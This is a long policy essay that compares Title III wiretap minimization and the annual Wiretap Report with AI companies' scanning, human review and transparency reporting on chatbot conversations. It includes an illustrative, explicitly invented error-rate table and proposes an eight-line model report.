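An agent can stop listening partway through a phone call, but an email arrives all at once. The Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged this in its report on the 1986 law that extended Title III to electronic messages. It gave the example of a page on which two paragraphs out of five are relevant, which someone would have to print and read in full before minimizing anything. The committee wanted the officials who first reviewed the text to delete what was irrelevant and pass on only the rest.

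*McGuire* tested this approach. The defendants belonged to the Montana Freemen, an armed anti-government group that had written more than 3,300 fraudulent checks. The FBI intercepted the group's faxes under a court order that set out how to handle them. An agent and a prosecutor used the sender, recipient and subject of each printed fax to decide whether it looked relevant. They sealed irrelevant faxes in an envelope and locked it in a drawer until they could hand it to the court.

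One defendant, Cherlyn Petersen, argued that the agents should have treated a fax like a phone call, reading it line by line with a ruler and skipping about thirty lines whenever the text became irrelevant. Gould rejected this, partly because the faxes included maps and tables and partly because conspirators may write in code. The FBI's method had to be reasonable, not the best available. He gave the agents credit for the envelope and the drawer, which kept the irrelevant faxes from everyone except the two people who had sorted them.

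In after-the-fact minimization, a first reader reviews intercepted messages and sets aside the irrelevant ones. Granick and colleagues quote a 2005 Justice Department manual that calls this "a necessity" for text messages, faxes and email. They found no authority that settles what happens to the messages set aside. In a Missouri case, *United States v. Harvey*, designated staff sealed irrelevant emails so that investigators could not see them, but other agencies may delete such messages, keep them or search them again. Courts rarely consider the matter, perhaps because Title III does not provide for suppressing illegally intercepted text.

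The Justice Department has written guidance on minimization, O'Brien's *Guidance for the Minimization of Text Messages over Dual-Function Cellular Telephones*. When the American Civil Liberties Union requested it, the department released the heading but completely blacked out the other 15 pages, according to Mangu-Ward's *Transparency fail*.

AI companies also minimize after the fact, if they minimize at all. In one respect they do better than the FBI did in Montana, because software does the first sorting and most messages never reach a person. But the FBI sorted only one group of suspects' faxes, under rules a judge had written.

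### Whether a machine's reading counts

If software does not intrude on anyone by reading a message, minimization would begin only when an employee opened a conversation, and companies could scan as widely as they liked. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended a similar view in a 2005 newspaper article about national security surveillance. He argued that a computer is not a sentient being and that letting it sift communications keeps most of them away from intelligence officers.

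Chatbots strengthen his argument. The user has asked a machine to read her message, and the model must process every word to reply. A classifier that processes the same words a moment later gives the company no new information unless it flags something. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1983, when it held that a trained police dog's sniff of a suitcase is not a search because it reveals only whether the suitcase contains drugs.

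Classifiers make mistakes, though, just as dogs do. Unlike the chatbot's reply, scanning also creates a record of a judgment about the user, which the company can store and act on. Software can suspend an account before anyone has read any of the conversation. In 1986, Congress widened the definition of interception to include "aural or other" acquisition of a message's contents, so a person no longer has to hear the message. Judge Koh let the Gmail users' lawsuit go forward even though the complaint was about automated scanning.

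People may also change their behavior even if no one reads what they write. Christakis argues that users who are unsure whether a chat is confidential censor themselves or avoid the uses that would help them most. Someone who decides not to ask about a symptom goes without an answer, whether a computer or a contractor would have seen the question.

Posner is right that having a person read a message is usually worse than having a machine read it. But machine scoring can still cause harm, depending on what the company does with the score. A spam filter that keeps no record of the messages it scans has almost no effect on anyone, while a reasoning model that writes a paragraph about a user's state of mind and attaches it to her account does much of what a human reviewer would do.

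### A billion conversations

Companies do not publish the error rates of their misuse classifiers in ordinary use, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 1,000 out of a billion conversations involve serious misuse. A classifier catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. A second filter, perhaps a slower model that processes the whole conversation, then keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones.

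| Invented figures | Conversations with misuse | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| Left after the second filter | 810 | About 10,000 |

Even with an error rate of one in a thousand, the classifier produces about 1,100 false flags for each true one because innocent conversations far outnumber real cases. If reviewers spent ten minutes on every flagged conversation, the work would occupy more than 4,000 people for a week. With the second filter, reviewers would read about twelve innocent conversations for each real case, and 45 people could finish in a week.

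The second filter discards 90 real cases, in addition to the 100 that the classifier missed. Hardly anyone would mind if these were spam, but if they involved biological weapons, a company might prefer to loosen the filter and read more conversations. A minimization rule should therefore let the limits vary with the harm, as Gould did when he wrote that graver threats give the police more leeway.

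The reviewers would do badly by the trial judge's measure in *Scott*, because only 7 or 8 percent of the conversations they opened would involve misuse, while about 40 percent of the calls on Jenkins's phone concerned drugs. But they would open only about one conversation in 90,000, whereas the agents in Washington listened to nearly every call. Rehnquist's caution about percentages applies here, since a company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

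An innocent conversation would have about a one in 100,000 chance of reaching a reviewer. If mistakes fell at random, someone who has 1,000 innocent conversations a year would have about a one percent chance each year of having one reviewed. But mistakes would not fall at random, because the software would probably flag crime novelists, emergency doctors and people going through a bitter divorce repeatedly and never flag most other users.

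The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the second filter rarely repeats the classifier's mistakes. If both mistake fiction for misuse, the filter might keep 10 percent of the false flags, and reviewers would read 100,000 innocent conversations to find the same 810 cases. The rarity of the misuse matters just as much. If only 100 of the billion conversations involved misuse, reviewers would find 81 real cases among the same 10,000 false flags. A company scanning for something very rare therefore needs a much better classifier than one scanning for something common, or its reviewers will read many more innocent conversations for each real case they find.

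### Limits for each stage

A minimization rule would have to cover every step from the first automated check to the last use of a conversation. The company would scan only for harms that had passed the necessity test, and the software would produce only a score for each of them, without summarizing the user's opinions, health or mood.

The FBI's instructions about people whose calls always prove innocent suggest another limit. Once reviewers had dismissed the same kind of flag on a novelist's account several times, the software could stop raising it. A criminal might pose as a novelist for a month to stop the flags, so a company would be unwise to apply this limit to flags about weapons of mass destruction.

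Storage is harder to limit in a consumer chatbot than on a wiretap, because many users want the company to keep their history. For those chats, the rule would have to restrict what the company searches for and how often. The rule could still limit how long the company keeps copies it makes for monitoring. In the invented example, more than 99.9 percent of the conversations the classifier flags are innocent. Instead of keeping flagged chats for up to two years, as Anthropic may, a company could have to discard its monitoring copy as soon as a second filter cleared the conversation.

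Petersen's ruler becomes practical when a person reads a conversation. A reviewer's screen could show only the passage that triggered the flag, with names masked, and reveal more only if the reviewer recorded a reason. Reviewers would resolve many flags from that passage alone. They would still need a way to see the rest, because the surrounding text often clears the user.

The company should also log who opened each conversation, as Anthropic already does for some business customers. In the Drimal case, a government exhibit showed how each agent had handled the calls, so the Second Circuit could see that three agents accounted for the eight worst calls while others had been "quite exemplary". The prosecutor also sent the judge periodic reports that gave the number of total, irrelevant and minimized calls. A company could report the same counts of conversations for each kind of harm.

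How long the company keeps a conversation should depend on what the reviewer decided. If she dismissed the flag, the sealed envelope in *McGuire* is a better model than immediate deletion, which would destroy the evidence that the software had made a mistake. For a short period, only an auditor or the user could open the monitoring copy, and then the company would delete it.

Lawmakers would also need to restrict later uses. Granick and colleagues mention *United States v. Ganias*, in which the government seized computer files under a warrant in November 2003. In April 2006 it still held files that the warrant did not cover, and could search them. Companies have more temptation than the police to reuse what they collect, since a conversation flagged for safety may also be useful for training a model. The rule could bar companies from using flagged chats for advertising or for general product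 work like Project Lily. It should also stop them from treating unrelated clicks as permission to reuse a conversation. Christakis found that in at least two chatbots, rating a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training.

Companies would object that they can't always tell at the time which messages will matter later. Gould made the same point for the police, comparing a conspiracy investigation to a jigsaw puzzle, and declined to limit agents to one look at intercepted messages. A company could have the same freedom if it had to justify each new search of old conversations as it justified the first scan. The company would miss some cases in which an old message made sense only later.

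### Designs that show people less

All these limits depend on employees following them, but a company can also build its systems so that employees see less. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. Claude extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and the system groups similar conversations together. Claude then writes a description of each group that leaves out personal details. The system drops groups that are too small, and analysts see the remaining descriptions instead of the conversations.

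Clio is useful for finding kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet, which otherwise requires people to read a sample of ordinary chats. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. But one person planning one attack would not form a group, so Clio would hide him. To act on a group, the company also has to trace it back to particular accounts, whose users are then no longer anonymous to the company. Claude still processes every conversation in the analysis, so Clio would not satisfy someone who considers it an intrusion for a machine to read their chats.

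Confidential computing uses hardware to keep employees from reading conversations. The processor runs a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect, and it can prove to outsiders which program is running. A company could run both the model and the classifier there and release only the reply and perhaps a flag. Users would then rely on the chip and published code instead of a privacy policy, although researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

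Detection gets worse because nobody can check the flags. In the invented example, software that blocked everything the classifier flagged would cut off about a million innocent conversations, or 10,000 with the second filter, and no reviewer could correct the mistakes. The company would also struggle to learn from the attacks it missed, and the protected program would need its own memory of past chats to catch misuse spread over many sessions.

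Christakis proposes a narrower solution, which he calls Sealed Mode. A chatbot would offer a clearly labeled setting for sensitive subjects, such as health, in which the company could not use the conversation for training or advertising. The company would keep the chat only briefly, and the chatbot would not carry what it learned there into other conversations. The company would also minimize human review and use encryption to enforce some of these limits. Christakis does not prescribe a particular design, and he says his recommendations need testing.

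Sealed Mode protects the people who have the most to lose if a stranger reads their chats, and leaves ordinary monitoring in place elsewhere. But a poisoner would choose the health setting too, and so might a suicidal person whom a reviewer might otherwise have noticed. A company could reduce the risk from poisoners by withholding detailed help with dangerous substances in that setting, though this would make it less useful to nurses.

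A minimization rule could also copy an exception from the FBI's instructions for Drimal's phone. Those instructions protected conversations between husband and wife unless they were discussing an ongoing crime. Agents had to listen to the start of each call to apply the exception. A sealed chat with a similar exception would need software to check every message for a few grave harms, and a person who could open the chat when the software found one.

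## What do the official wiretap reports reveal, and what do they miss?

A judge who reviews a wiretap, as Sullivan did with Drimal's, sees one investigation, but Title III's third duty is meant to show Congress and the public all the wiretaps together. Judges and prosecutors report theirs every year to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which sends Congress the totals as the Wiretap Report. The history of these reports shows how well such reporting works when the people who do the monitoring supply most of the numbers.

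### Who has to report

Section 2519 of Title III, titled *Reports concerning intercepted wire, oral, or electronic communications* in the U.S. Code, sets the reporting deadlines. Each January, judges must report every wiretap order they issued that expired in the previous year, whether they granted it as requested or changed it, and any application they refused. Prosecutors must report by March 31. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to send Congress "a full and complete report" on the applications, orders and extensions by June 30.

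Prosecutors supply most of the detail. Under the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Reporting Instructions* (2012), they report how many days the tap ran, how many people and communications it captured, and how many of the communications were incriminating. They also report whether encryption kept police from understanding what they intercepted, what the tap cost, and how many arrests, trials, motions to suppress and convictions followed. The form has no line for minimization, so the report can't show whether agents stopped listening when they should have.

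The U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) excludes wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the separate law for spying and terrorism cases. Officials also do not have to report recordings that one party to the conversation agreed to, or devices that log only the numbers a telephone dials.

The instructions also tell officials who did no wiretapping not to file anything, so a county that did none looks the same as a county that forgot to report. In 2025, 48 jurisdictions had wiretap laws but only 25 reported using them, and the report gives no way to tell whether the other 23 did any wiretapping. The California Department of Justice's own yearly *Electronic Interceptions Report* avoids this problem by listing the counties that reported no activity.

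### The figures for 2025

Judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps, 873 federal and 862 state, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. That was 24 percent fewer than in 2024. Drug crime was the most serious offense in 51 percent of applications, followed by conspiracy at 7 percent. California accounted for 37 percent of the state wiretaps.

The average wiretap ran for 47 days because judges often extend the thirty-day limit, which works more like a monthly review in long investigations. One drug investigation in the Los Angeles area lasted 330 days. A year earlier, a tap in Queens, New York, ran for 683 days on 24 extensions, according to the U.S. Courts.

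Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by the end of 2025. Trials take time, so the 9 percent conviction rate at that point doesn't show how many of the people arrested were guilty. Prosecutors reported another 1,217 convictions that year from wiretaps that had ended in earlier years.

The 24 percent drop is hard to interpret, partly because the 2024 count was unusually high. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported 416 wiretaps, down from 1,157 in 2024, and explained that it had cleared a historic backlog of cases that year and was now back to its normal level. The Administrative Office does not say whether the DEA had been behind on its investigations or on its paperwork. The investigations arm of the Department of Homeland Security reported 23, down from 133, and blamed government shutdowns, new priorities and staff losses, among other things.

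These agency figures don't fit the national totals either. The DEA's count fell by 741, but the national total fell by only 562. For 2024, the DEA's and Homeland Security's wiretaps together come to about 1,290, roughly the number that federal judges authorized, which would leave almost none for the FBI. Perhaps the DEA counts wiretaps that state judges approved, but an outsider can't tell from the report.

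### How much of the listening is useful

The office also publishes the average number of communications captured per wiretap and how many of them prosecutors considered incriminating. The figures below come from the 1998, 2008, 2014 and 2015 editions of the Administrative Office's *Summary of Interceptions of Wire, Oral, or Electronic Communications*.

| Year | Orders authorized | Orders with a reported installation | Communications per order | Incriminating per order | Share incriminating |
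|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,329 | 1,245 | 1,858 | 350 | 19% |
| 2008 | 1,891 | 1,809 | 2,707 | 514 | 19% |
| 2014 | 3,554 | 2,433 | 4,348 | 886 | 20% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 2,753 | 6,422 | 1,454 | 23% |

About a fifth of what the police captured was incriminating throughout this period, but that percentage doesn't show how much more each wiretap came to capture. An average order took in about 1,500 communications that prosecutors did not count as incriminating in 1998, and nearly 5,000 in 2015. The 2,753 orders with data in 2015 captured almost 18 million communications in total, incriminating or not. Text messages probably explain much of the growth, since a one-word text counts the same as an hour-long call.

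California's report gives figures for each wiretap order. Investigators in one Los Angeles drug case judged 85 percent of 9,995 communications incriminating and seized 70 kilograms of cocaine. Another Los Angeles wiretap captured 39,864 communications involving 2,479 people. Only 3 percent of the communications were incriminating, but the wiretap led the police to about 324 pounds of methamphetamine. That result supports Justice Rehnquist's warning in *Scott* against judging a wiretap by its percentage of irrelevant calls, but it also shows how many people the police may overhear to make such a seizure.

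### The missing reports

For 329 of the 1,735 orders in 2025, or 19 percent, the Administrative Office received a report from the judge but no usable data from the prosecutor. Some prosecutors may have held back data to protect an investigation, and others filed late or left out required information. For these orders, the public learns that a judge approved a wiretap but not what it captured or whether it led to an arrest. The share of orders missing prosecutors' data was higher in 2014, at about 30 percent, and in 2024, at 24 percent (558 orders).

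The cost figures are weaker still. The average of $92,963 per wiretap is based on 804 orders, fewer than half of the total. The 2023 average was about $1.7 million because it included an investigation in Suffolk, New York, with a reported cost of $4.5 billion. That figure was almost certainly a clerical error.

The office checks the reports it receives and leaves out any with problems serious enough to stop it from processing the data. It does not disclose how many it rejected in 2025. The published total therefore counts only wiretaps that officials reported properly, and it may be lower than the actual number.

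Late reports have also made past totals too low. The office initially counted 1,891 wiretaps for 2008, but late filings raised the number to 2,632, according to IVN's *US Wiretap Data Getting Worse*. News stories had already reported the lower number. Late filing may matter less now, since the office still gives the total it first published for 2015.

Another problem is that prosecutors fill in the report's overlapping offense categories in different ways, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, which still calls the report the only regularly published account of wiretapping that goes beyond anecdotes. Narcotics fell from 79 percent of applications in 2015 to 51 percent in 2025, but another 32 percent of the 2025 applications came under "other offenses", a heading that includes some drug crimes. Part of the decline may therefore reflect how prosecutors classified cases rather than a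 change in police work.

### The telephone companies' count

The police usually need a telephone company to set up a wiretap, so the companies can count wiretaps too. In Just Security's *Wiretap Numbers Don’t Add Up*, privacy lawyer Albert Gidari added up the figures that AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile published for 2014. The four companies had carried out 10,712 wiretaps, three times the 3,554 the courts reported.

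The gap between company and official counts had already appeared by 2012, when Sprint disclosed about 52,029 wiretap orders over five years, more than double the official total for all companies, according to IVN's *Numbers for Cellphone Wiretaps by Government Don't Add Up*. The gap remained in 2015, when the four companies reported 11,633 wiretaps and the courts reported 4,148, according to Gidari's *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* (2016). Facebook reported another 296 that year and Google 15.

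Gidari went through the possible explanations in Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up*:

- The courts count a wiretap in the year it ends and the companies in the year they carry it out. But the wiretaps that run past New Year at one end of the period roughly cancel out those at the other.
- The companies may count each extension as a new wiretap, while the courts count an order and its extensions once. Adding every extension in 2014 raises the courts' figure to only 5,046.
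- The police may serve one order on several companies. But a company has nothing to install unless the target's telephone is on its network.
- One order may cover several telephones, which the companies might count separately. Gidari accepted that this could explain some of the gap, but the official table listed 3,552 devices or locations in 2014, about one per order.

The device table may be poor evidence, though. California's report for 2025 lists 317 cell phones for 317 orders, yet its notes describe a murder case in Alameda County where one order covered several telephone lines. If the national table also records one telephone per order whatever the true number, it can't rule out orders with many telephones. If the companies counted every extension and every telephone separately, an average of about two telephones per order would close the gap for 2014.

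That explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. The Administrative Office was reportedly looking into the gap in 2015, and a year later Gidari told a reporter that "no one seems to have an adequate explanation", according to Stanford CIS's *US wiretap figures don't match what the phone giants are saying*. He also asked whether all judges file their reports. Lawyers, judges and lawmakers had complained for at least 15 years that the official wiretap report undercounts orders, according to The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021).

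The mismatch probably continues. AT&T's *Transparency Report* lists 544 wiretaps for the second half of 2025. If the first half was similar, AT&T carried out about 1,090 wiretaps that year, while the courts counted 1,735 nationwide.

Gidari also mentioned a wiretap that the courts could not have counted. A state prosecutor had forged a judge's signature to wiretap her boyfriend, a detective, for about a year. The telephone company believed the order and presumably included it in its figures. A count based on reports from judges and prosecutors will miss wiretaps they never authorized or want to hide, so the telephone companies' count is valuable even when nobody can reconcile it with the official one. When an AI company scans its own users' conversations, no outsider keeps a second count of what it flags.

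### Testing what officials claim

Judges almost never refuse a wiretap. The Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2005* lists one denied application that year. The office also reported one denial in 2014, and judges denied none in 2015. California's judges approved all 317 applications they received in 2025. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* treated the 2015 figure as proof of the courts' "overwhelming deference" to the police. The California Department of Justice, however, interprets the state's figure as a sign that prosecutors apply only when they have a good case.

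A fair judge may approve every application if applicants know the standard and prepare carefully, but so may a judge who barely reads the papers. California's judges changed or amended 11 of their orders, which suggests that some of them read closely. But the trial judge in Rice's case found that the agent had misled the judge who approved that wiretap. The Wiretap Report would have recorded it as an ordinary approval, because approval figures don't show whether the reasons given were true.

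The reports' encryption figures have been more useful. In 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, was arguing that encryption had eroded the bureau's ability to collect evidence under court orders, and the Obama administration was looking for ways around encryption. The Intercept pointed out that police had encountered encryption they couldn't break in only 11 of that year's 4,148 wiretaps.

Ten years later, the same statistics support the police. In 2025 they encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not decrypt 486 of them, or 28 percent of all the orders. These figures may understate the problem, because prosecutors did not report on every order and investigators may not bother to apply for a wiretap when they know a suspect uses an encrypted app. Still, the count is more credible because it once embarrassed the officials it now supports.

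The Wiretap Report doesn't cover locked phones, and the FBI's figures on them show that official numbers can be wrong without a regular count. The bureau told Congress and the public that it could not get into about 7,800 phones, but a later review suggested the true number was about 1,200, according to *Dahda v. United States*, a page by the privacy group EPIC.

Detailed tables also let outsiders catch honest mistakes. California's report gives the average length of a wiretap in 2025 as about 27 days, but its table records 17,175 days of interception across 317 orders, or about 54 days each. The lower number seems to be the average of 18 county averages, which gives Alameda County's one wiretap as much weight as the 144 in Los Angeles County.

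### Whether publication restrained wiretapping

The yearly totals give little sign that publication restrained the police. Judges authorized 1,329 wiretaps in 1998 and 4,148 in 2015, and the office published the numbers each year. Granick and colleagues conclude that Title III did not prevent the growth of wiretapping since 1968, though it may not have caused it. Congress received the reports every year while it expanded the list of offenses that can justify a wiretap, so the figures evidently didn't alarm it much.

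The total has fallen by 58 percent since 2015. The Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2021* (2022) recorded 2,245 wiretaps for 2021, and the 2025 total was slightly below the 1,773 of 2005. Publishing these figures probably didn't cause the decline, because officials also published them while wiretapping grew. Encryption is a more likely cause, since a wiretap that yields only scrambled text wastes money. Changes in drug enforcement, which accounts for most wiretaps, probably contributed too.

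The police may also have found an easier way to get the same messages. In the second half of 2025, AT&T received 11,506 search warrants and similar court orders for stored content such as texts and voicemail, about 21 for every wiretap. The Wiretap Report does not cover these. If investigators now read messages from storage that they would once have intercepted, the number of reported wiretaps could fall even as the police read more private conversations. An AI company that reported its real-time checks but not its searches of stored chats could give the same false impression.

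Publication may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how many wiretaps the police would have run without the reporting requirement, and a prosecutor who expects to fill in a form might drop a weak application, which the statistics would not show. The reports can also help identify places that deserve a closer look. Riverside County, California, obtained 104 wiretap orders in 2025 and reported no arrests from them, while Ventura County reported 36 arrests from six orders. Riverside may have a good explanation, such as long investigations still under way or cases that federal prosecutors took over, but someone with the power to demand that explanation has to notice the figure and ask.

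Cost has probably limited wiretapping more than publicity has, since the average wiretap in 2025 cost more than many people earn in a year. Cost doesn't limit AI companies' scanning in the same way because scanning is so cheap.

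## What do AI companies publish about their monitoring?

AI companies mostly decide what to publish about their monitoring, whereas Congress decided what the Wiretap Report must count. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures every six months on child abuse material and government requests for user data, and Anthropic's also cover the accounts it bans.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11 percent of appeals succeeded.

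That 11 percent covers only the bans that users appealed, about one in 29. Applied to every ban, it would mean that Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake in six months, but the people who appealed were probably unlike those who didn't. Someone who has lost access to her work for no reason she can see has a strong motive to appeal, while a scammer can open another account. The true error rate may therefore be below 11 percent. It is probably above the one ban in 270 that Anthropic reversed, because some innocent users give up and the people who decide appeals make mistakes.

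Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules about which countries may use Claude. Its total of banned accounts therefore covers more than misuse, and could include both someone who planned a cyberattack and someone who wrote a cover letter from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. For the previous six months, Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Between the two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to 11 percent, while the share of bans that led to an appeal stayed at about 3.5 percent. Bots rarely appeal, so that last share should have fallen if the extra bans came from more automated accounts. Perhaps a new classifier made more mistakes, or the staff who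 handle appeals became more lenient. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the reasons for its bans.

### Reports of child abuse material

The companies publish their fullest figures on child abuse material, which they must report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic lists 15,079. These totals don't show which product attracts more abuse per user, because ChatGPT has far more users than Claude and the companies may count reports differently.

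OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in early 2025, and a year later the number was 69 percent higher. More users, better detection and more abuse would each cause an increase. When OpenAI published the early 2025 figures, it explained that the total includes follow-up reports with extra information and that it may file several reports about the same user or image.

Anthropic breaks down its total number of reports by method. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports of known images, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Another 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the published total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. For late 2025, Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of content instead of counting reports, so the two totals can't be compared to work out how much its reporting grew.

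Google publishes company-wide figures. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that Google had sent the Center 53,000 reports in 30 days, and that about 11 percent included at least one file that its software tagged as probably AI-generated. Google tags these files wherever they came from, so the figure doesn't show how many people used Gemini to make them. Google also lets people appeal when it restricts their accounts for misusing its AI products, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It could presumably count those appeals, as Anthropic does.

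### Government requests

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for content, meaning what users typed or uploaded and what the model produced. It received 620 for other data, such as names, email addresses and payment details. It also received 28 emergency requests, in which officials seek data to prevent a death or serious injury.

Both companies gave more detail for the second half of 2025. The table combines the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for that period.

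| July to December 2025 | OpenAI: received | OpenAI: gave data | Anthropic: received | Anthropic: gave data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content requests | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-content requests | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI handed over content in most cases but gave data in only one of ten emergencies. Its headline totals for 2026 leave out how often it gave data, although requests for content had nearly doubled and the other two kinds of request had nearly tripled.

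Governments asked Anthropic for the content of conversations twice in those six months, while the company banned 1.45 million accounts on its own initiative. Many of those bans may not have involved anyone reading anything, but the contrast suggests that government requests are a small part of what happens to users' data. The request figures are also more comfortable to publish than the number of chats the company's own reviewers opened would be, because they make the company look like it protects users from the state.

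### When a law sets the categories

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content, covering government orders, complaints, moderation the company does on its own initiative, and the use of automated tools. Companies used to file these reports in incompatible formats, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The EU now requires common templates, with figures for each country and category of content, and the first reports using them were due in February 2026.

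The templates required OpenAI to sort its European enforcement by type of violation, method of detection and kind of penalty. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes counting rules that could easily lead readers to misunderstand the results. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, presumably because no other category fitted better. If it removes a piece of content and closes the account, it counts two actions. A user's report stays under the category the user chose, even if OpenAI decides the violation was of another kind.

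The letter also says that OpenAI calculates how fast it acts on a broad category by taking the unweighted median of the subcategories' medians, so a subcategory with three cases counts as much as one with three thousand. California's wiretap report has a similar flaw in its average wiretap length.

OpenAI reported that it received no government orders under the Act in 2025. That figure covers only binding orders that EU authorities issue under two of the Act's articles, so it is compatible with the 309 requests for user data in the table. It also doesn't rule out other requests from European officials about ChatGPT users. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* counted 31 orders for its search engine in the first half of 2026.

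The Act also asks companies for the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on this but gives no error rate. OpenAI said that trained staff had usually reviewed violations that could lead to a user losing their account, and that internal experts checked the staff's work. It also reported that a new version of its moderation software had scored 42 percent better on an internal test, but without the old score, readers can't tell how often the software is wrong. To get error rates from companies, a law needs to define the error rate and require a number.

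The EU Digital Services Act doesn't fit chatbots well, because lawmakers wrote it mainly for services where people post things for others to see. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, and Anthropic says the reporting templates are not always suitable for such a service. Some of the enforcement it reports consists of web links that its search supplier blocks at Anthropic's direction.

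Other companies' reports depend on how the Act classifies their products. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists 30 reports for 2025, including separate ones for two versions of its Copilot assistant. Google reported on Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube for the first half of 2025, but not on the Gemini app. Meta and X file reports on their social networks, but these are a poor guide to what happens to conversations with Meta AI or xAI's Grok.

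Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. Anthropic says Claude is well below that threshold. ChatGPT is above it, and in April 2026 the European Commission was assessing whether to treat it as a very large search engine, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

### OpenAI's promised report

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says the reports will explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other dangers, and will include anonymized examples and "relevant data".

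OpenAI promised to share "meaningful findings" but hasn't said which data it will publish, which leaves it to decide what is meaningful. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made no commitment to publish bans, referrals by country, or the error rate of the software that guesses whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's announcement gave the number of police referrals for one quarter, with no earlier quarter for comparison.

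The same announcement introduced a new automated penalty. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Crime novelists and frightened people would want to know how often ChatGPT ends conversations like theirs by mistake, but OpenAI has not committed even to counting the conversations that ChatGPT ends.

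The fixed schedule is still valuable because a company that publishes figures every six months can't wait for a good quarter, and it will have to explain why a number has disappeared. This depends on OpenAI keeping the same measures from one report to the next, so the choice of measures in the first report will matter a great deal.

### Why threat reports are no substitute

Both companies also publish threat reports that detail particular cases of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, whose "sovereignty" index rated Russia favorably. The campaign seems to have reached few people, and OpenAI said its elaborate construction was what set it apart from others.

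OpenAI's case reports help other companies recognize the methods they describe, but OpenAI chooses the cases because they are unusual. Readers don't learn how many investigations found nothing, or how many innocent users' chats the investigators read. Similarly, if California published only its most impressive wiretaps, the public would hear about drug seizures but not about Riverside County's wiretaps, which produced no reported arrests.

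### A model report

Section 2519 of Title III is a better template because it requires officials to report every wiretap, including those that produced nothing. An equivalent report for AI companies could have eight lines. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI and Anthropic publish now.

| Line | What the company would count | Published now |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scanned | Real-time checks, with searches of stored chats counted separately | Neither company |
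| Flags | Flags for each category of harm | Neither; the EU reports count actions by category |
| Human reviews | Conversations that a person opened, and the reason | Neither company |
| Share confirmed | Reviewed flags that proved correct, by category | Only tests of one OpenAI classifier for images |
| Bans | Banned accounts, by reason | Anthropic, as one total |
| Reversals | Appeals and overturned bans, by reason | Anthropic, as totals |
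| Referrals | Reports to the police, and what came of them | OpenAI, a rounded total for one quarter |
| Retention | Flagged conversations still in storage, and their age | Storage rules, without counts |

Most lines have a counterpart in the wiretap statistics. Conversations scanned correspond to the communications a wiretap captures, and confirmed flags correspond to the captured communications that prosecutors consider incriminating. Reversals roughly correspond to successful motions to suppress evidence. Human reviews have no counterpart, because the Wiretap Report leaves out minimization.

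For the invented company from the discussion of minimization, the report would list a billion conversations, about a million flags, some 10,800 human reviews and 810 confirmed cases. If the next report showed five million flags and still 810 confirmed cases, the public would know that the software was flagging many more innocent people without finding more misuse, and the company would have to explain the change.

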